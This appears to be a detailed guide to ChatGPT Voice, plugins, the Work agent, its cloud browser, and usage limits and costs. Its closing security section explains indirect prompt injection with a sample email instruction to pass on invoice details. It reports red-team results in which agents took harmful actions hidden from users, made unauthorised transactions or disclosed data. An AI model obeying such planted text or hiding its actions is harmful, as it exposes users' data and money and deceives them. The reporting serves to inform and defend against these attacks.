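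Sending email may not work on every device. Timms, who updated his guide in October, writes that ChatGPT can send replies on the web, one at a time, with the user approving each. He co-founded Drag, which sells software for Gmail, so he has a commercial interest in pointing out the limits of ChatGPT's Gmail connection. But OpenAI also warns that a plugin's features can vary between desktop, web and mobile. If Dana can't send the email from ChatGPT on her phone, she can copy the draft into the Gmail app.

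### Free plans, several accounts and iCloud

Every plan includes the plugin directory, but access to individual plugins depends on the user's plan, region and other factors. The directory shows only plugins that the user's plan supports, so it is the best guide to what Free and Go users can use. Users on both plans can use October's iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins.

Whether Free users can connect Gmail is less clear. Timms describes connecting it as a feature of paid plans. When OpenAI let users connect several Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts accounts on 28 August, it listed Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise but not Free or Go. On 17 September it extended support for several accounts to more plugins and said the feature was available on all plans. This may have given Free users access to the Google plugins too, but the announcement doesn't confirm it.

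Some plugins need the desktop app and don't work on a phone under any plan. The directory labels them "Desktop only". Apple Messages, for example, runs in the desktop app on recent Macs, so an iPhone user can't use it to send a text through Live.

Support for several accounts is particularly useful for calendars. A parent can connect work and personal calendars, then ask aloud whether a school meeting on Friday clashes with anything in either. Each connected account can have its own permission setting, so the parent might let ChatGPT make low-risk changes to the personal calendar but have it ask before changing the work one. Someone with two email accounts connected could send a message from the wrong one, so it helps to name the account when asking and check it on the approval card.

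The iCloud plugins take more setup than most. Mail and Calendar are separate plugins, and each needs an app-specific password, which Apple generates for a single outside app. Mail also needs an address ending in @icloud.com, @me.com or @mac.com, while Calendar needs the main email address of the Apple Account, which may be different. Both plugins can look up contacts but not change them, and neither handles Apple's Reminders. OpenAI released them for the web, desktop and iOS, so they aren't available in the Android app.

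### A reviewer's test

Five days after the release, Eric Hal Schwartz described trying plugins by voice in TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Voice's new plugin support*. The change sounded fairly small to him until he used Live for everyday tasks such as dinner. Previously, he would have asked ChatGPT what to cook and then opened a grocery app himself, but now he could keep going by voice.

His experience supports OpenAI's main claim for the feature, that a conversation can now lead directly to a task in another service, but one reviewer's impression doesn't establish how reliable it is. OpenAI lists purchases among the actions that may need extra review, so someone who plans a meal and fills a basket by voice will probably still have to return to the screen and tap to place the order.

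## How Voice creates documents and carries out longer tasks in Work

To give Work a task by speaking, the user opens ChatGPT on a phone or the web, chooses Work instead of Chat, and selects the Voice control. The exchange sounds much like any other Live conversation, but the request goes to the Work agent.

### From a spoken goal to a finished file

Suppose someone says, "Compare the three catering quotes we got for the conference and write me a two-page recommendation." GPT-Live delegates the task to Work, which divides it into steps without the user having to list them. Work might find the quotes in Gmail, look up the number of guests in a spreadsheet on Google Drive, check the caterers' websites to see what each price includes, calculate the cost per guest and write the document. OpenAI built Work with technology from Codex, which more than a million people were already using for work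 outside software development. OpenAI has said little about how the agent plans a task.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises users to describe the outcome they want and add any files, constraints and criteria for judging the result. These details are easy to leave out when speaking. For example, if a user asks for a caterer without mentioning that a third of the guests are vegetarian, the agent may recommend the cheapest one, even if its menu is mostly meat. ChatGPT can ask follow-up questions, and the user can type a detail or attach a file during the call.

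Besides documents, spreadsheets and presentations, Work can produce Sites, which are interactive web pages or small web apps, such as dashboards or project trackers, that users can share through a link. OpenAI's announcement of Voice in Work doesn't mention Sites, but Voice can use whatever tools Work has, so it should be able to create one from a spoken request. Plus and Pro users need a desktop browser to edit a Site after publishing it.

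Presentations also need a larger screen at some point. On 16 October OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Slides, a collaborative presentation editor, to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users on the web and in the desktop app. Plus subscribers can ask Work for a presentation, but OpenAI did not include them in the Slides release.

While Work is running, its written responses and results appear in the chat. The user can interrupt to ask about progress or change the instructions without repeating the original request. In an example from OpenAI's *Using voice*, a guide to the desktop version, the user asks for three ideas for a team event, tells ChatGPT to turn the strongest two into a five-slide presentation, and then says, "Show me the latest version and what still needs my input." That last request is useful in any long task because the answer shows what the agent is waiting for. OpenAI doesn't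 explain whether a correction changes finished parts of the work or only later ones, so after a major change it makes sense to ask Work to recheck what it has already done.

OpenAI's evidence that Work saves time comes mostly from its own staff and selected customers. At the July launch, it reported that its finance team had cut the month-end close and forecasting from days to hours, and that a salesperson had used Work to turn notes from a customer conversation into a tailored prototype within 24 hours, which normally takes weeks. OpenAI gave no error rates, and both examples predate Voice in Work. OpenAI also suggested starting with a task the user already knows well, which is good advice for spoken tasks too, because someone who knows the material is more likely to notice a wrong figure.

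### After the call ends

On the web and on phones, Work runs on OpenAI's computers. The user can hang up, lock the phone or turn it off, and an unfinished task can continue in text in the same chat.

This is useful because a call may end before the user intends. OpenAI lists several possible causes, including reaching a usage limit or the maximum session length. To keep talking while using another app or with the phone locked, the user must turn on "Background conversations" in the Voice settings. Since 31 August, iPhones have also been able to show content from a Live conversation on the Lock Screen.

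A task can continue after the call ends, but Work pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation from the user. If the agent reaches a login page five minutes after the user hangs up, it may make no further progress until the user opens the chat. It therefore helps to ask what Work will need before ending the call. OpenAI may also pause or stop a conversation that uses GPT-6 Astra if its monitoring suggests that the agent has misinterpreted the instructions.

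Some tasks run without a call once the user has set them up. Work can run a task on a schedule or start one when something happens in a connected app. For example, it can draft next steps whenever a client posts feedback in a particular Slack channel, provided the user has added @ChatGPT to that channel. Creating these event-triggered tasks is one of the few things users can do in Work on a phone but not in the desktop app, which can only display them. Users can create them in supported mobile apps and on the web.

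### The cloud browser

When a task involves a website that has no suitable plugin, Work can use the cloud browser, a web browser on a remote computer, to read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT chooses when to use the browser without the user having to select it, and may use a connected app instead if the app can do the job directly.

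On 25 August OpenAI made the browser work on some websites that require a login, for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's examples include checking the cost of a blood test on an insurer's website and booking an appointment at the DMV, the American agency that issues driving licences. By late November OpenAI offered the cloud browser on paid plans other than Go, in supported regions.

ChatGPT pauses three times during the DMV booking. By default, it asks before opening a website it hasn't used before. At the login page, it shows a secure form where the user enters a username, a password and any security code. When it finds a suitable appointment, it asks for confirmation before booking.

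Users can reduce the first kind of interruption. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the web address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. "Always allow" gives it access to every site, which OpenAI advises against. Users can also allow or block individual sites. None of these settings removes the final confirmation, which OpenAI intends for actions that would be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal or similar commitment. For example, ChatGPT needs confirmation to make a payment, but should not need it to compare two electricity tariffs. Users have to give this confirmation on screen, as they do with connected apps.

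OpenAI says that passwords entered in the secure form go straight to the remote browser, and that the model never sees them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing, in which a fake page tries to steal login details. The user can also inspect the web address and the live page. OpenAI warns people never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. Reading them aloud would carry a similar risk, since spoken words go to GPT-Live and may appear in the transcript.

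The form hides the password, but once the user has signed in, ChatGPT has to read the account's pages to do the task. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data under Settings > Cloud browser. This saves repeated logins, but a later task may be able to use an account the user has forgotten about.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the August release, reported mixed results. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and sometimes ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take control of a browser window that had frozen. On an iPhone, one site with a simple login worked immediately, and another worked after the reviewer took over to complete several CAPTCHAs. ChatGPT then collected and analysed the requested data on both sites, and the reviewer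 could use the same logins from the Mac.

This was one person's experience of a day-old feature, and OpenAI says it keeps working with websites to improve compatibility. But OpenAI can't fix some of the failures, because each website decides whether to admit automated visitors. If a site refuses, the user has to open it in an ordinary browser. Logging in is a larger problem for spoken tasks, because it requires looking at a screen and typing. Anyone planning to use a site that requires a login while on a walk would do better to sign in beforehand.

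### Continuing on a computer, and what phones can't do

Cloud-based Work chats sync across devices, so the user can start a task on a phone and continue it on a computer, or the reverse, without transferring files. The desktop app can also run tasks on the computer itself, but OpenAI's description of what syncs does not include those local chats.

Voice in the desktop app has advantages over Voice on a phone beyond directing several agents in one conversation. On a Mac, it can look at the frontmost window if the user turns on "Screen context", according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (2026). Someone could point out a badly placed chart by saying "take a look at this" instead of describing it. The desktop app also has a built-in browser where the user and ChatGPT see the same page, with fuller support for logins and downloads than the cloud version,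 according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

| | Voice in Work on phones and the web | Voice in Work in the desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Where tasks run | In the cloud | In the cloud or on the user's computer |
| Files on the computer | No direct access | Yes, with permission |
| Browser | Cloud browser | Built-in browser |
| Several agents in one conversation | Not among the features OpenAI lists | Yes |
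| Seeing the user's screen | No | Frontmost window, on a Mac |

On a phone, the main limits are these:

- **No files from the computer.** Work on a phone cannot open a report saved only on a laptop. The user has to upload it first or keep it in a connected service such as Google Drive.
- **No video, screen sharing or Library search.** These limits of Live apply in Work too.
- **One Voice conversation at a time.** A user can leave one task running and call about another, but cannot hold two calls at once.

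iPhone users have a way round the first limit. After pairing the phone with a computer, they can reach desktop Voice through a feature called Remote. The phone then controls work on the computer, including work with local files. It is easy to confuse this with Voice in Work on the phone, which needs no computer. OpenAI's guide mentions Remote for desktop Voice only on iOS, so Android users shouldn't count on it.

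### An illustrative example

Ines is an imaginary Plus subscriber who manages two cafés, one by the harbour and one at the station. She has to present the summer's sales to the owners that afternoon. The sales figures are in a Google Drive spreadsheet, and the staff discuss problems in Slack. She has connected both services to ChatGPT.

1. **She briefs Work on a walk.** Before leaving, she opens Work on her phone and starts Voice. "Make a six-slide presentation comparing sales at the two cafés from June to August. Use the sales spreadsheet in Drive and the staff comments in Slack, and finish by saying which café should get longer opening hours." Work starts collecting the material.
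2. **She corrects it.** Ten minutes later she asks how it is going. ChatGPT tells her that the station café sold more, £78,200 against £70,200. Ines remembers that the harbour café closed for two weeks in July. "Compare sales per day open, not totals. Harbour was shut for fourteen days."
3. **She hangs up.** Work keeps going in the cloud and finishes the presentation while she buys lunch.
4. **She reviews it on her laptop.** The same chat is in her browser. The fourth slide correctly gives £900 a day for the harbour café, which opened on 78 days, and £850 for the station café, which opened on all 92. But the second slide still has a chart of total sales with the headline "Station leads". She types a correction and checks the closing dates in Slack before she presents.

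Without the correction, the owners might have extended the hours of the wrong café. Ines caught the problem because she knew about the closure and happened to ask for an update. Work might have found it in the Slack messages, but she could not have relied on that. The leftover chart is an invented but plausible error, and it would be much easier to notice on a laptop than in a spoken summary.

### Separate modes or one assistant

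Ines had to choose Work before she began speaking. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had offered a similar choice in its assistant, Claude, between an ordinary chat mode and Cowork, a separate agent for longer tasks. On 16 September, a week before OpenAI brought Voice to Work on phones, Anthropic (2026) began combining the two for Pro and Max subscribers, so that they could ask a quick question or request a report "without choosing a mode first". Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, describes this as going from three modes to two. The programming tool, Claude Code, remains separate.

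Every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*. Anthropic had already joined the two products' memories in August, so Cowork could use what someone had told Claude in a chat (The Next Web, *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*). The product merger reached users gradually, and Vonk (2026) warned in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that two people on the same plan could get it on different days.

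The argument for merging is that people shouldn't have to understand a company's product range before asking for something. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Two Claudes for One!*, called the division between chatting and working one of Claude's more confusing distinctions. Heath, a technology journalist, had argued in July that merging Cowork with chat in the mobile app could bring this kind of agent to people who aren't early adopters. The merger also has a commercial motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, presents it as part of Anthropic's attempt to build a "superapp", a single app for many purposes.

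The case for merging Chat and Work is stronger for voice, because people often work out what they want as they talk. Someone might ask Live about trains to Lisbon, then about hotels, and then say, "Put all that in a spreadsheet with the costs." If the conversation began in Chat, they would probably have to start again in Work to give the agent the job. Keeping both chats in the same Project should help, since a Work chat can use the project's context.

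OpenAI's separate Chat and Work modes give the user more control over when an agent starts. "Could you look into heat pumps?" might be a request for two sentences or for a twelve-page report, and the choice of mode makes it clearer which one the user wants. Tasks in Work also count towards a separate allowance, and an employer's administrator can turn Work off and leave Chat available.

Vonk observes that Claude itself now decides whether to give a quick answer or start a longer task. It may therefore start a long job when the user wanted a quick answer, or give a quick answer when the user wanted a document. Users keep some control over what Claude does after it decides, because Anthropic lets them choose between automatic and manual permissions in each conversation, with manual as the default.

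For typed requests, the two designs seem about equally good, since switching modes takes a second when the user is already looking at the screen. For speech, a single mode is probably better. To reduce the risk of starting a long task by mistake, ChatGPT could first say, "That will take about twenty minutes. Shall I start?" A spoken "yes" would be enough, because a mistaken one would waste some of the user's allowance but wouldn't send an email or spend money.

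## Usage limits and costs

When someone speaks a task to Work on a phone or the web, the conversation uses minutes from the daily Voice allowance, and the task counts towards the plan's Work usage. OpenAI prices the task the same way whether the user speaks or types it, so speaking directly adds only the Voice minutes. Speaking may also increase Work usage indirectly. If a user gives a vague spoken request and corrects it three times, Work has to redo part of the job, which uses more of the Work allowance.

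Users who run out of Voice minutes can keep using Work by typing. Users who have reached their Work limit have been able to keep talking to Live in Chat, but a change that reached some subscribers in November may end that.

### Voice limits by plan

OpenAI measures Live usage over a rolling 24 hours, and time spent talking to Work counts towards the same limit. An hour used at 6 p.m. becomes available again at 6 p.m. the next day, not at midnight. The table gives the limits listed on OpenAI's Voice help page in mid-November 2026, which were the same as in late October.

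| Plan | Included Live time in 24 hours | Charge for more |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Limited, with no figure given | Not offered |
| Go | 3 hours, with the smaller voice model | Not offered |
| Plus | 3 hours | Not offered |
| Pro 100 ($100 a month) | 15 hours | Not offered |
| Pro 200 ($200 a month) | Unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse | None |
| Pro 500 ($500 a month) | Not listed, but probably unlimited | Not listed |
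| Business Standard | 3 hours | 1.25 credits a minute |
| Business Premium | 15 hours | 1.25 credits a minute |
| K-12 Teachers | 3 hours | Not listed |
| Enterprise, Edu and Clinicians, paying in credits | None | 1.25 credits a minute |
| Enterprise, paying in dollars | None | $0.05 a minute |
| Legacy Enterprise and Edu | 3 hours | Not listed |

The entry for Pro 500 is an inference, because OpenAI launched the plan on 29 September and its Voice help page still had no row for it in November. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes Pro 500 as having the highest included usage of the three Pro plans, so its Voice limit is probably at least as high as Pro 200's.

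The limits for Go, Plus and the two older Pro plans date from 9 September, when OpenAI moved Go to the smaller, weaker voice model. It also stopped switching Plus and Pro users to that model when they reached their limit, so a Plus subscriber who runs out now has to type or wait.

Three hours a day is plenty for giving instructions, enough for 36 five-minute briefings. People who leave Live running while they cook or drive are more likely to reach the limit. They can't buy a little more time, because OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists Work, Codex and the Word, Excel and PowerPoint add-ins among the features that credits support, but not Voice. A Plus subscriber who regularly needs more than three hours would have to move to Pro.

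### What a Work task uses

Work usage depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes, so how long a task takes is a poor guide to how much usage it consumes. An agent that spends most of an hour waiting for slow websites may use less than one that reads three long reports in ten minutes.

As an example for organisations that pay for usage, suppose a task involves 200,000 tokens of new input, 2 million tokens of cached input (material the model has already processed and reuses in later steps) and 40,000 tokens of output. These token counts are invented, but the prices come from OpenAI's credit rate card of early November and its dollar rate card of late November.

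| Model in Work | Cost in credits | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 150 | $6.00 |

The same task would cost $4.00 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, the models would not all use the same number of tokens, and a cheaper model may cost more if it fails and has to start again. But because prices differ a hundredfold, the choice of model will usually affect the cost much more than the choice between speaking and typing.

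Personal subscribers don't pay these prices while they are within their allowance, but a more expensive model can use it up faster. Fast mode can also do this, since OpenAI counts it at 2.5 times the standard rate. Plus subscribers get limited use of Astra in Work and can buy credits for more.

Plus subscribers also have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on Work. OpenAI had removed the five-hour limit after releasing GPT-5.6, but *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it was bringing the limit back from 25 August for Plus, though not for Pro. OpenAI said this would help it manage its computing resources and keep the weekly allowance generous. For Plus and Pro, Work can also share its allowance with Codex and the Office add-ins, so programming may leave too little for a report requested by voice later that day.

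On 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500, and increased it on Business Premium. It also cancelled a cut that it had announced to some Pro 200 subscribers a month earlier, and doubled the allowance of Pro 200 subscribers on the lower level, so that everyone on the plan had the same amount. Plus subscribers got no increase, and the Voice limits didn't change. OpenAI says that doubling the allowance doesn't guarantee twice as many finished tasks.

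Some of that gain may not have lasted. Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* on 26 November that OpenAI had corrected a billing mistake from the GPT-6.2 launch, and that paying users could now reach their limits up to 40 percent faster. At worst, an allowance that covered seven tasks would now cover five.

Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* said OpenAI was also testing a single allowance for Chat and Work with some Pro subscribers, and that the change would reportedly reach Plus, Pro and Business in December. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* quotes one reaction to the new limits in its title, and its later *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes a Plus user. At that pace the allowance would last 28 minutes, though a single complaint is weak evidence of what most people will experience.

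It isn't clear whether Voice minutes will remain separate under the shared allowance. Even if they do, the searching and reasoning needed to answer a spoken question in Chat could start to reduce what is left for Work. Anyone planning a long spoken task may want to check Settings > Usage first.

Subscribers who run out of Work usage can often buy credits, which last 12 months and are normally non-refundable. OpenAI also offers automatic top-ups on some accounts. These are convenient for tasks that continue after a call, but they may happen when the user isn't watching, so a monthly maximum is worth setting.

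### Example: a Plus subscriber

Tom, an imaginary Plus subscriber, spends 20 minutes on a call explaining a market report to Work and answering its questions. After he hangs up, Work takes another hour to finish.

- **Speech:** Tom has used 20 of his 180 Voice minutes, or 11 percent. He has 2 hours and 40 minutes left, and gets the 20 minutes back a day later. The hour after the call uses no Voice time.
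- **Work:** The whole task counts towards his five-hour and weekly limits, exactly as if he had typed the request. If he had already used up his allowance and the task was the size of the one in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost him 25 credits.

If Tom had stayed on the line until the report was ready, he would probably have used 80 Voice minutes, or 44 percent of his daily limit. OpenAI doesn't explain whether silence counts toward the limit on personal plans, but it bills developers who use GPT-Live in their own products for the whole time a session is open. That includes time when nobody is talking and the background model is working, and time when the microphone is muted. OpenAI advises developers to close the voice session during long tasks. The same advice suits Tom, who can start another call when he wants an update.

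According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, the mobile app has been able since August to detect when a background conversation seems inactive, ask whether the user is still there, and end the call if there is no reply. This makes forgetting to hang up less of a problem.

### Example: an organisation with 50 staff

An organisation on an Enterprise agreement pays $0.05 a minute for Voice. Each of its 50 staff spends 15 minutes a day on calls.

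- **Speech:** 50 people × 15 minutes × $0.05 comes to $37.50 a day. Over 21 working days that is $787.50, or $15.75 for each person.
- **Background model for spoken questions:** OpenAI charges for this separately, at the model's token rates. Web searches cost another cent each, plus the tokens needed to read the results. Four searches per person would add $2 a day before tokens.
- **Work tasks:** If each person also starts one task a day like the one in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol adds $50 a day, or $1,050 a month. GPT-6 Luna would add $3 a day and GPT-6 Astra $300.

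The Voice help page lists only the price of $0.05 a minute, so a manager who budgets from it will underestimate the bill. According to the rate card, the background model costs extra even when nobody uses Work. Discounts in the organisation's agreement may lower any of these figures.

OpenAI charges by the connected minute, so the cost depends on how long people stay on the line. If all 50 staff waited on an open call for another half hour each day while their tasks ran, the cost of speech would triple to $112.50. Telling staff to hang up after giving their instructions is probably the easiest way to save money.

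An organisation of this size could choose Business instead. OpenAI charges $25 a month for a Standard seat, or $20 with annual billing. Fifteen minutes a day is well within the three hours each seat includes, so the staff's calls would cost nothing extra. Work tasks would first use each seat's included allowance.

### Voice in the desktop app

The limits in the first table apply to Live in Chat and to Voice in Work on phones and the web. OpenAI states that Voice in the desktop app has separate pricing and limits, so a Plus subscriber's three hours on a phone may not apply in the desktop app. Where an organisation pays for extra usage, OpenAI meters the time connected to desktop Voice separately, but tasks started by voice use the same pool of usage and credits as other Work and Codex tasks.

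When OpenAI brought Voice to Business workspaces in July, it charged about 6 credits a minute for Voice in Work and Codex on the desktop. Voice in Chat came with one free hour and then cost 5 credits a minute. The tasks themselves cost extra, as they do now.

The July desktop rate of 6 credits a minute has probably lapsed. OpenAI's November credit rate card lists Voice at 1.25 credits a minute, with no separate desktop rate. The dollar rate card lists desktop Voice separately at $0.05 a minute, the same as in Chat. The two cards match if a credit is worth four cents, as the token prices for GPT-6.1 Sol also imply. At that value, the July desktop rate was $0.24 a minute, almost five times the current rate. A 15-minute desktop call that used 90 credits in July would now use about 19.

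### Why speech costs more to run than text

Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, published when GPT-Live launched in July, describes voice as typically more expensive and "token-heavy" than other ways of using an AI model. OpenAI told Axios that the cost of inference (running a trained model) had fallen enough for it to offer the new voice models to free users as well.

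OpenAI's older Realtime voice models use more tokens for speech than for the same words as text. OpenAI counts one token for every tenth of a second of the user's speech and one for every twentieth of a second of the model's, so a minute of speech is 600 tokens from the user or 1,200 from the model. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the same words would be roughly 200 tokens as text. The older models also process the whole conversation again for each reply, which makes later turns more expensive, although caching reduces the cost.

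Full-duplex speech probably adds to this, because GPT-Live has to process the silences that a detector filtered out for the older models. This may be why OpenAI charges developers for GPT-Live by time instead of by token.

OpenAI gave Axios no figures for the fall in costs it claimed. The price of extra Voice in Chat use on Business plans fell 75 percent, from 5 credits a minute in July to 1.25 by late October. That is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove that costs fell by as much, since companies also cut prices to attract users.

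The personal plans also depend on most people talking much less than they are allowed to. At the rate Enterprise customers pay, the Pro 100 daily limit of 15 hours of speech would cost $45, so if a subscriber used the full limit every day, their usage would cost more than the monthly subscription by the third day.

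## Security, safety and privacy

When ChatGPT reads someone's email or Slack messages, it reads text from other people, including strangers. Plugins let Live read whatever arrives in an inbox, and the same connection may also let ChatGPT search old messages and send new ones.

### Instructions hidden in messages

A prompt injection is text, such as a line in an email or on a web page, written to make an AI follow someone else's instructions. It can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of the email as text, and has to determine which instructions to follow. Suppose a user asks Live to summarise the morning's unread messages, and one of them contains a line telling AI assistants to find a recent invoice and pass on the details. A vulnerable model may follow that instruction, even though the user wants ChatGPT to treat it only as part of the email's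 content.

Security researchers call this an indirect attack because the attacker never talks to the model. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the rules. Voice probably makes an indirect attack harder to notice, because someone who only hears GPT-Live's summary of an email can miss an odd paragraph they might have seen by opening it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents with indirect prompt injections. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and of government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots and agents that operate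 a computer. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user, a failure that a person on a voice call would be least likely to catch. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least sometimes. Gray Swan develops security tests for AI, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them, but the companies whose staff co-wrote the paper have an interest in showing that agents are secure.

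An attacker can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on a Gray Swan test from late 2025 in which a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63 percent. Rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did worse, with rates as high as 92 percent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The actual figure of 63 percent suggests that the model resisted some kinds of attack almost every time and was fairly vulnerable to others.

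OpenAI's models have improved a good deal since then. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own automated attacks and from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic has reported a similar Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 5, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

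| Test | What counts as a success | Weaker result | Stronger result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Each attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks | Each attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% |
| Selected attacks on OpenAI's models | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
| Similar test of Anthropic's models | At least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.5% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% |

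The two 8.5 percent figures measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5 percent of individual attempts, while Astra reached that rate only when the attacker had 15 attempts. The tests in the last two rows may not have used the same attacks, so they don't prove that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's rates, which come from test environments. Most emails contain no attack, but email lets an attacker reach many people easily. A thousand attacks as good as those in OpenAI's automated test would succeed about 38 times against GPT-5.6 Sol and twice against Astra.

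The choice of background model therefore affects security as well as quality. A Plus subscriber in September was probably choosing between GPT-5.6 in Chat and Astra in Work, and Astra's risk in the 15-attempt test was less than a third of GPT-5.6's. Smaller models aren't necessarily more vulnerable, though. TechRepublic reports attack success rates of 3.32 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, both slightly lower than Sol's.

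Astra's September results are weak evidence about the models most people now use in Chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published the day those models began to reach Chat, has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the newest models in Work.

### OpenAI's defences against prompt injection

OpenAI's main defence is to train Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built that learns to find prompts that fool a model. The training teaches Astra to resist these attacks while still completing the user's task. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests, which may overstate Astra's resistance because Astra was trained against the same kind of attacker. Gray Swan's attacks are probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist new kinds of attack from outsiders.

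Another of OpenAI's tests more closely resembles a workplace chat. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where messages urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions 52 percent of the time. Astra engaged in 27 percent of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

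OpenAI also gives the agent a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. Its tests of this policy used realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. They measured how often the agent did something the user hadn't wanted:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
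|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, especially for transactions. Most of Astra's improvement came from the model itself. The policy did not measurably reduce Astra's data disclosures, perhaps because disclosure can occur in a step that looks routine, such as attaching a file or sharing a document.

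The approval card adds a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone, but it protects users only if they read it. The default permission setting shows no card for requests that only read messages. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Users can limit the damage by giving ChatGPT narrow tasks and disconnecting apps it no longer needs. "Summarise Priya's email about the launch" exposes the model to one sender's text, while "go through my inbox and deal with anything urgent" exposes it to every sender's and lets it decide what to do.

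### Attacks carried by sound

Live picks up other sounds in the room as well as the user's voice, so someone else's words can also reach the model through audio. They could come from a video playing nearby, or from a recording that an attacker has altered so that the model detects something a person would miss. OpenAI listed "audio-specific perturbations" among the things its testers tried before GPT-Live's launch. It reported no separate result for them, only a general conclusion that its safeguards held up in later rounds of testing.

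Those testers tested a voice model that couldn't access anyone's email. In July, a successful audio attack might have produced an unsafe answer. Since September, it could also lead to a request to a connected account. However, an audio attack can't approve any action that shows a card, because the user has to tap a button and can't approve by voice.

On 6 October OpenAI began letting paid subscribers upload audio files for ChatGPT to transcribe and summarise. Recordings deserve the same caution as emails, because one from a stranger can also contain instructions for ChatGPT.

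### The GPT-Live safety tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, published with the July launch, deals mostly with what the voice models might say. It compares them with Advanced on two sets of difficult prompts. For the first, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations, and tried to remove personal information. For the second, it wrote prompts based on its safety policies and converted them into speech. A perfect score is 1.00.

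| Subject | Real speech: Advanced | Real speech: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
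| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better than Advanced on requests for help with illicit behaviour, and better on every subject in synthetic speech. GPT-Live-1 mini showed a similar pattern. But OpenAI built the real-speech test around cases where Advanced had not given ideal answers. Any competent new model would tend to do better on those cases, so the improvement in ordinary conversations may be smaller.

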